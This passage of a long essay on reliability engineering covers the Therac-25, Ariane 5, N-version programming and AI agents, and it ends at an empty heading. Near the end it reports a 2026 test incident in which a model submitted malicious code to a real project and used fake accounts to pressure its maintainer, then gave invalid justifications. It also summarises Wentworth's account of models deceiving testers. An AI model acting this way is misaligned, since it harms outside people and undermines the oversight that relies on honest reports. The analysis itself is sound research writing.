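Leveson's more basic objection to these numbers is that reliability and safety are different properties. A system can be unsafe even when every part works. Thomas (2015) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded 40 metres above the ground and briefly set off the sensors that detected touchdown. The software shut down the engines, as required, and the lander fell and was destroyed even though no component had failed.

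The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows how a system with a good record can still be dangerous. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and that AECL took this as a sign of safety. Yet even 30,000 treatments without an overdose would show only that the overdose rate was probably below one in 10,000.

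In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records. The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target and passed the resulting radiation through a filter that evened it out. Because the filter also greatly weakened the radiation, the beam had to be about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the target and filter into place for X-rays, or moved in magnets to spread the weaker beam for electrons. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient would receive a huge dose.

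The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off in such a case. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no explanation of where the number came from.

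The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. The patient felt "red-hot" heat, and the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers said it could not. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds, and its display showed that no dose had been given. The operator pressed a key to proceed, as operators often did, and kept doing so until the machine had stopped five times. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

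AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part, and told customers that the change had cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. The Canadian radiation regulator and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic both wanted a separate device to check the turntable, but AECL did not fit one. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that winter, the hospital ruled out the machine as the cause, partly because of AECL's claim.

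In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The program had already begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. Because of a bug, the program checked for changes to the prescription only during the first part of that time. Her correction appeared on the screen and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

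The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The radiation had overwhelmed the detector, so the screen showed a large underdose, 6 units instead of 202. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the accident. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and said it could not give an overdose.

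Three weeks later, the same thing happened to another patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reconstruct what she had typed. They found that the malfunction appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, which explained why AECL had not been able to reproduce it. The machine became more dangerous as its operators gained experience, because new operators typed too slowly to trigger the bug.

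AECL repaired that bug, but a different one caused the last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987. While the operator was setting up the machine, the program repeatedly added one to a counter. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the counter wasn't zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button when the counter was at zero. The patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and died in April. The Boeing 787's generators had the same kind of fault.

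Leveson and Turner list poor programming practice among the causes of the Therac-25 accidents, and it is fair to argue that better programming would have saved these patients. But the Tyler bug, which killed two people in Texas, was also in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 kept blowing its fuses. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that unusual ways of editing the prescription were triggering the same bug. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the bug was only a nuisance.

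The US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian counterpart had hospitals stop routine use of the Therac-25 in February 1987. AECL's final repair plan included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and the separate turntable sensor that AECL had declined to fit after the Hamilton accident. An official at the agency wrote that he could not be certain AECL had found every dangerous software fault, but was confident that the new protection would prevent catastrophic results.

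### A simple system that can stop the plant

The repaired Therac-25 followed a long-established practice in dangerous industries. Engineers remove the hazard where they can, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one. Otherwise, they add a protection system that detects a few dangerous conditions and puts the plant into a safe state, which in a radiotherapy machine means turning off the beam. The protection system does much less than the main controls, so engineers can keep it simple, examine it thoroughly and test it separately.

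A separate shutdown system makes a reactor's reliability more practical to test. Suppose the ordinary controls allow a dangerous condition once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 10,000. An accident would then occur about once in 100,000 years, or roughly once in a billion hours. To support the claim about the shutdown system, engineers need some 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure, instead of 3 billion hours of operation. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would do better than one failure in 10,000 demands.

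The multiplication works only if the same problem can't disable both the controls and the protection system. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the shutdown system may fail to detect an emergency when the reactor needs it. Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, a look back 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. People also still ask too much of a single system. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. Littlewood and Strigini were discouraged to find that the requirement for a proposed successor was one in a billion, which would take 3 billion simulated emergencies to demonstrate.

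A protection system also needs a safe state to put the machine in. A train can stop, but an aircraft at 10,000 metres has to keep flying, so its engineers can only design it to hand control to a simpler system. Even where stopping is safe, people learn to override a machine that stops too often. Some Therac-25 operators saw 40 minor malfunctions in a day, so they pressed the key to proceed.

### Counting runs and miles for AI

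The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent, with runs in place of hours. If an agent completes 300 representative tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A company that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day could still see ten of them fail. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need 3 million runs without a failure and a dependable way to check each result.

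The testing would also have to finish before anything changed. Pan and colleagues count new models, reference documents, tools and prompts among the changes that can make earlier evidence out of date. If a provider replaces the model every three months, the company has to complete and check about 33,000 runs a day, and then start again. An average score can also hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for agents because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still score well.

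Among AI systems, driverless taxis have come closest to demonstrating reliability through extensive use. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injury than the human benchmark. The researchers worked for Waymo, and estimating how often human drivers would crash on the same streets takes some judgement, but small errors in the benchmark could not explain so large a difference.

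Deaths are too rare for the same mileage to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. American roads have about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths over that distance, with an even chance of none. A record with no deaths would show only that the cars' rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, which is more than four times the national average. To show with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is below that average, Waymo would need about 240 million miles without a death, or 380 million with one.

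A growing fleet can cover such distances, which no aircraft maker could do before certification. But Waymo updates its software as the miles accumulate, so the total combines the records of many versions. This is reasonable if each new version is at least as safe as the last, but the miles driven by earlier versions cannot show whether it is.

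## Three views on whether these methods carry over to AI

The calculations for AI agents and driverless taxis depend on engineers being able to count an AI system's failures and work out a rate, as they would for a disc or a shutdown system. Reliability engineers tend to think this approach is sound once they have adjusted their terms. An optimist about AI might reply that better models will soon fail too rarely for anyone to need such methods. A pessimist would expect the methods to stop working just when models become capable of serious damage.

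### The model as an unreliable part

Tandem built dependable machines from parts that broke, and Pan and colleagues think engineers can do something similar with AI. They treat the model as one part of a system that also includes documents, software tools, memory and the people who use its output. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part appears to have failed, so a test of the model alone could miss the problem.

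They hold that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions the claim covers) and evidence. For a clinic's booking agent, the definition of failure would have to include showing one patient another's details, even if the booking was right. The envelope might cover patients who write in English and one calendar program. The evidence would come from tests before launch and records afterwards, and it would no longer support the claim if the clinic changed the calendar program.

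They define failure more strictly than most. They count an agent as failing if it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, and as succeeding if it notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a person. This standard makes sense for an agent that acts on its conclusions, because a lucky guess may be wrong the next time. But it is hard to apply because a model's written reasoning can be misleading.

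Pan and colleagues also go through the standard methods and note what engineers must reinterpret in each.

| Classical method | What changes for AI |
|---|---|
| Reliability over a stated period | The job includes reasoning, searches, tool calls and coordination, as well as the final answer |
| Listing how each part can fail and what would follow | The list must cover memory, conduct and the connections between parts |
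| Accelerated testing, which adds stress to bring failures on sooner | Stress means reworded requests, unbalanced training data or traps in what the agent reads |
| Counting repeated failures | Use may be in miles, hours of work or tool calls, and failures may cluster |
| Tracking improvement as engineers make repairs | Retraining a model or tightening its permissions counts as a repair |
| A written case that the system is reliable | The evidence expires when the model, documents or tools change |

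Pan and colleagues apply the counting method to driverless cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report every disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. Four companies reported 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, at 224, but the lowest rate, at 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was seven times Waymo's. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied so much that this could have been chance, so Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor it rather than reporting progress. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because the count leaves out cases where a car does something hazardous and no one takes over.

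Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. Companies publish accounts of incidents but seldom say how many tasks the agent completed in the same period, so no one can calculate an incident rate. Pan and colleagues consider the controls they recommend for agents sound practice, but concede that no one has yet measured their effect on reliability in the field.

Other engineers broadly share this view. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' reports, collects 193 practices for building and testing the system around a coding model. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (2026) argues that the unreliability of agents is a reason to make control systems central to the engineering problem, and that it doesn't prove the move to agents is an illusion.

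Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability transfers directly. A failure rate depends on the mix of requests, but an agent that browses the web may meet pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. People also disagree about whether an agent has failed when it gets the right result in an unsafe way. Pan and colleagues would answer that a company can limit the conditions in which an agent operates until it can defend its reliability claim. That is possible for a booking agent but would defeat the purpose of a general assistant. The two groups differ mainly about the order of work. Rabanser and colleagues want to start measuring before anyone has settled the definitions, and point out that software engineers counted defects long before they had formal models of reliability.

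### Better models as the remedy

Small improvements in a model can make a large difference to long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, about ten times as many, although the improvement would hardly show in a test of single steps.

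*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment on this effect. The researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, yet even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not diminish. Running a model several times in parallel and combining the outputs did not produce the same gain, which suggests that improving a component can help more than adding redundant copies.

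*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models also succeed in a larger share of attempts at tasks they are able to solve. This was true on every benchmark compared except one on health. In hacking exercises, advanced mathematics and command-line work, the gains were greatest on the harder tasks. *BAS* (2026) reports that larger and more accurate models tend to give more trustworthy confidence estimates, though with many exceptions.

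These measurements do not establish that greater capability alone will close the gap. Rabanser and colleagues raise that argument as a possible objection and answer it. They agree that a model that is always right is also consistent and can safely express complete confidence. But they think this doesn't matter in practice, because today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep devising harder ones.

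Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, depending on how predictable their failures are. Suppose each handles 90% of a shop's returns correctly. If one fails on all gift-card purchases and nothing else, the shop can send those returns to a person. If the other fails on an unpredictable 10%, the shop has to check every return or accept the losses.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan found only modest gains in the reliability of AI agents over 18 months. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, they discuss how they could be wrong, since even that trend would bring agents to 100% in about three years if it continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think high-stakes unsupervised work requires between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt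 that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

Their assumption makes the optimist's timetable slower but still possible. If each tenfold cut in errors took two years, an agent that is right 90% of the time would reach 99.999% in eight. A more serious problem is that errors may not be independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first mistake. It also finds diminishing returns from model size, contrary to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model given a correct plan has fewer ways to go wrong than one that has to make its own decisions.

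Long pieces of writing pose a similar problem. According to *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), larger models began with gaps in their knowledge that were up to 7 times smaller, but their accuracy declined up to 39 times more as the text went on. The 39-fold difference probably sounds worse than it is, because the smallest model's accuracy had little room to decline. On one test, sources supported only 8.7% of its claims.

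Errors also compound more slowly if some are caught and corrected along the way. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, and a check catches nine in ten errors and has the agent repeat those steps. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, accuracy per step rises to about 99.9%, roughly what a model that made a tenth as many errors would achieve without the check. A company can therefore improve reliability with either checks or better models, provided the checks can catch the kinds of errors the model makes.

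### When trial and error stops working

Repair depends on someone seeing the failure and being able to fix it afterwards. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend (AI alignment), considers what happens if one of these conditions does not hold. He accepts that engineers in most fields succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. If this also works for alignment, he reasons, humanity will probably survive advanced AI, so people who want to improve the odds should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. This argument can be right even if those cases are unlikely.

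His readers already knew two of his cases. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right on the first attempt, or a system might behave well during tests to deceive the people running them. He spends most of the essay on more ordinary causes.

One is a bad incentive. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard and docks their pay when more appear. The developers respond by stopping their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and no one fixes the unreported problems. Gray, by contrast, had wanted parts that report an error and stop.

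Wentworth thinks a common way of training language models has the same flaw. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they liked. The raters penalise the mistakes they notice, but if they regularly overlook another kind, training leaves it uncorrected or even favours it. This can happen even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. How much it matters depends on how often the raters share a blind spot, and the essay gives no measurements. Developers can limit the damage with checks that don't rely on a person's impression, such as running the code a model has written.

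Testers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home, and it works as promised. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing how well it generates power would not reveal that risk. Asking a second AI what to worry about may not help a person who cannot judge the answer, just as a medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder could not tell which of two advisers was right about it. Other harms appear slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to show how it harmed people.

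One objection is that organisations routinely hide problems from themselves, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century capabilities. The argument therefore depends largely on whether an AI could do irreparable damage. Leveson argues similarly against running a reactor until it has an accident, but she could cite accidents that had already happened.

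Trial and error can also work partially. Researchers who cannot safely test a dangerous system can often study a smaller version of the problem, for example by deliberately putting a flaw in a weak model and checking whether testers find it. Engineers have had much less success in fields where they could not experiment at all, which is a reason to look for such substitutes before giving up on trial and error.

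Recent events have made it harder to assume that AI failures are always accidents. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted, and that the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real, and it frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real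 people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor. In the July incident, however, the institute's security staff discovered the problem from unusual data transfers, without relying on the model's explanation of its behaviour.

### Where the predictions differ

The three positions imply different answers to questions that researchers can investigate.

| Question | Established methods carry over | Capability closes the gap | Trial and error fails |
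|---|---|---|---|
| Do failures coincide? | Often among copies of one model, less often when the checks have a different design | Less and less, because failures of every kind become rare | Yes, because similar training leaves similar hidden flaws, and deceptive systems might wait for the same opportunity |
| Can people notice and predict failures? | Yes, if they define failure in advance and keep records of what the agent does | Increasingly, as models become better judges of their own confidence | Less and less, because training removes the visible signs first |
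| Can people undo the damage? | Usually, if irreversible actions need a person's approval until the controls have proved themselves in use | They will seldom need to | Usually, but not in the case that matters most |

The case for Pan and colleagues' approach would be weaker if separately designed checks kept missing the same failures. The optimist's case would be weaker if newer models failed less often but in ways that were harder to foresee. Wentworth's view is the hardest to test, because he would expect a long record without visible problems whether the problems were absent or hidden. Planting known flaws and counting how many the testers find would at least show how far such a record can be trusted.

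What companies do with these answers also depends on who bears the losses when a system fails. The developers in Wentworth's story knew about the errors and had the skill to fix them. They kept quiet because reporting an error cost them money, while the customers bore the consequences of leaving it in.

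## Whether redundant versions fail at the same time

On 4 June 1996 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched its new rocket, Ariane 5, for the first time. After about 40 seconds it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The rocket carried two identical units that measured its angle and movement. One guided the flight while the other ran alongside, ready to take over. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units stopped for the same reason, the backup one 72-millisecond cycle before the active unit.

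Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned each unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it ran for the first 40 seconds of flight because that had let Ariane 4's crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A value that depended on this speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value a signed 16-bit number can hold, so converting it to that format failed. Programmers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they thought it could never get that large.

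Each unit then reported the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required for any such error. The rocket's main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the second unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Gray wanted parts to stop like this when they detected an error, but his backups usually succeeded because the bug depended on a temporary condition. The Ariane fault was what he called a Bohrbug. Both units ran the same code and sensed the same motion, so both were bound to fail. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the shutdown rule on a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, and pointed out that the rule had switched off two healthy units that could have kept sending their best estimates. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists repairs that included turning off the alignment routine after lift-off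 and no longer shutting down the processor when it detected a fault.

### Voting among different programs

Two copies of a program share every bug, so N-version programming has the program written several times and takes a majority vote on the results. Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen, who proposed it in the 1970s, wanted separate teams to work from the same specification without consulting one another. Voting detects errors when the programs disagree, so it doesn't need a test that can recognise a bad result, as a recovery block does.

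Suppose three programs each fail on a given input with probability p, and their failures are independent. The vote fails if exactly two programs fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Together these come to

3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small

If each program fails once in 1,000 runs, a system that votes among the three fails about three times in a million, which is 333 times less often than a single program. If each fails once in 100,000 runs, voting reduces the failure rate by a factor of more than 33,000.

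Given these potential gains, some advocates thought the individual programs hardly needed testing. Avižienis suggested that combining versions that had not gone through the usual checks might both lower costs and raise reliability. Someone else proposed buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. Both systems compared the two programs' outputs rather than taking a vote. If the outputs differed, the Airbus system disconnected itself and the railway system turned the signals red.

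### The experiment of 1986

The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, which nobody had properly tested. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program. It read simulated radar echoes, checked them against 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

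Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests.

To test for independence, they used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same input by chance. The programs' failure counts imply about 127 such inputs in a million, but there were 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. More than half of the 1,255 inputs caused at least three programs to fail, and two inputs caused eight to fail.

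The effect is even clearer in individual pairs of programs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics. But the cosines of 179.9 and 180 degrees differ by less than two parts in a million, so a computer with limited precision may treat them as equal. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Two programs with this mistake failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults in the early analysis all involved programs from both universities. The student with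 the most experience of real-time programming made several of the common mistakes.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from the one small problem they had tested, and they did not conclude that voting was useless. They later reported that voting reduced average failures from about 700 per million inputs for a single program to about 40 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the group's figure would have been about one.

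### The critics

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length and answer them somewhat angrily.

The critics complained that the students had followed no common development standard and that 200 tests were far too few. They argued that the experiment had therefore measured the quality of a "casual programming process" and was weak evidence about N-version programming done properly. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the average failure rate of 0.07% was much better than any the critics had published for their own programs. One of Kelly's experiments had an average failure rate of 27%, although Knight and Leveson concede that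 its tests may have been chosen to be difficult.

Avižienis and Lyu also had a rival result from an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Six teams wrote flight-control software, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and that different faults can also cause this. Avižienis and Lyu had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether their programs failed independently. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for the interceptor, and set out many of the algorithms the teams had to use. Knight and Leveson thought this left the programs little room to differ.

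Joseph made the narrower point that a vote gives a wrong answer only if a majority of programs agree on it, yet the experiment counted the system as failed whenever two of the three programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson thought a system that produces no answer has also failed. That standard is right for a missile interceptor or an aircraft in flight, but too strict for the Gothenburg railway, where a disagreement only stops the trains.

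The evidence went against the critics on the main question. A NASA-led team that included Kelly collected the same kind of data from 20 programs and also rejected independence. The critics had a better case on the value of careful development. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares the later experiments. In NASA's, a group of three programs failed about a quarter as often as a single program. In a later flight-control experiment that used a stricter version of the UCLA method, three programs together were about 13 times as reliable as one after a first round of acceptance tests. After a second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults.

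But by then most of the single programs had no known faults either. Bishop acknowledges the paradox that voting deserves the most confidence when the programs are unlikely to need it. Testing can also increase the proportion of faults that are shared. In an early German experiment with reactor software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, which every team had read. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification.

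### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Programs written independently can still fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using a model in which some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. For randomly chosen programmers, the chance that one program fails is the average of θ over all the inputs. The chance that two both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. The failures are independent only if that variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard.

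Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, one programmer in ten gets any given hard input wrong, and nobody fails on the other 99%. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 of all inputs, or 100 in a million.

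With three programs and a majority vote, the chance that the system fails on a hard input is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Over all inputs, that is 280 failures in a million, compared with three if the programs failed independently. Voting therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6 instead of 333. No programmer in this example copied another or misread an ambiguous specification. One program's failure shows that the input is hard, so the chance that the next program also fails rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

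Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would write a program that handles a particular input wrongly, a majority vote of three programs will be wrong on that input 65% of the time, and adding more programs pushes the figure towards 100%.

Bishop describes another way failures can coincide. Many of the interceptor's conditions are met if *any* set of radar points passes some test. If a program misjudges one set, the mistake affects the result only on inputs where no other set passes. Those inputs are the same for every program, so unrelated mistakes can cause failures together. He thought this made the interceptor something of a worst case, and that it could raise the rate of joint failures by a factor of ten or even a hundred. Other tasks hide errors less, but NASA's programs, where this effect had little scope, still failed together because their programmers had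 misunderstood the same things.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, so that different inputs are hard for each. The chance that two programs both fail is then the average of θ_A × θ_B, where A and B are the two methods. If method A has trouble with 1% of inputs and method B with a different 1%, the two programs in the example never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If half of the hard inputs are hard for both, they fail together 50 times in a million, half as often as two programs written by the same method. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even when the two methods'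 difficulties don't offset each other.

Redundant versions sometimes have faults that never make them fail at the same time. Bishop worked on a project in which two reactor-protection programs had faults in similar functions. One program always erred by giving a 1 and the other by giving a 0, so, by luck, one of them was always right. A project manager can require different methods, but can't easily tell beforehand which inputs will be hard to handle with each method.

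### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing a program several times used to cost several times as much, so N-version programming was limited to a few railways, reactors and aircraft. Coding agents have removed most of that cost. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 interceptor specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and counted failures the same way Knight and Leveson had.

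More than half of the agents' programs never failed, a far better record than the students'. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected by chance. The agents' programs were probably no closer to independent than those in 1986, when the ratio was about ten. One of the agents' programs failed 10,469 times, which raised the number of joint failures expected by chance and so lowered the ratio. Among the programs in Pascal alone, joint failures were 155 times as frequent as expected.

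The most common mistake was in geometry. Two of the conditions require checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake gives the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. Ron and colleagues trace most of the joint failures to weaknesses in the specification, but the geometry mistake looks more like a plain error. They found ambiguity in two other conditions, which concern angles.

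They then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, voting reduced failures in a million from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average would have been about 0.3.

| Per million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
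| The same, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting cut their failures only by a factor of three, compared with about 17 for the students. This is probably because many of the agents' programs shared one mistake. The published counts fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. At least two of those 18 would then appear in 31.3% of randomly chosen groups of three, so a group would fail on an average of 131 inputs (31.3% of 419). Among the students' 27 programs from 1986, no single fault appeared in more than four, by Bishop's count.

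About 68% of the groups never failed, and nearly all the rest failed 419 times, so the average of 131 describes hardly any actual group. Much of the fall from 387 to 131 also comes from the one very bad program, which any two better ones can outvote. Without it, the average program would have failed 173 times, and voting would still have left roughly 120 to 135 failures.

Ron and colleagues regard their result as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. Voting does protect against picking a faulty program, and extra versions are now cheap enough to make this worthwhile. A program picked at random had a 56% chance of being faultless, and a voting group of three had a 68% chance. But that gain is much smaller than the one people hoped for in the 1970s. The experiment also covers a single task, whose specification has been public for decades, and the models' training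 data probably overlapped.

### Different models, languages and prompts

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) published a broader study a month later, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 competition problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests, formed groups of three and five from the rest, and compared the benefit of voting with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if one program solves 80% of problems, a group of three solves 84% by voting, and a group of three independent programs would solve 90%, then voting has achieved 0.4 of the gain expected under independence.

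Overall, groups of three captured 0.43 of it and groups of five 0.44. The share of problems solved rose from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Whether the programs came from different models mattered most.

| Groups of three that share | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.27 |
| The same language | 0.37 |
| The same style of prompt | 0.41 |
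| None of these in particular | 0.43 |

With five programs from the same model, the share fell to 0.24. Prompting a model for an unconventional solution barely changed where its programs failed. All 12 models gained more from being grouped with other models than with more copies of themselves, and the best pairing captured a share of 0.59. The models most often failed together on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed.

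Nogueira and colleagues examined some 650 faulty programs by hand and found less variety than the test results had suggested. For one problem, 34 programs failed 16 different combinations of tests, but most contained the same basic mistake, which was to rely on totals when the answer depended on how values were laid out on a grid.

No pair of models did better than the best single one. The strongest pair solved 97% of problems, and one of its two members solved 98% alone. A customer with access to one clearly better model may therefore do better to use it alone than to let weaker ones outvote it. The study did not include the largest models available, and several of the 12 were small or old, so the success rates will soon be out of date. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which gives some support to the optimistic view that progress will reduce shared failures.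 But separate programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### When one model checks another

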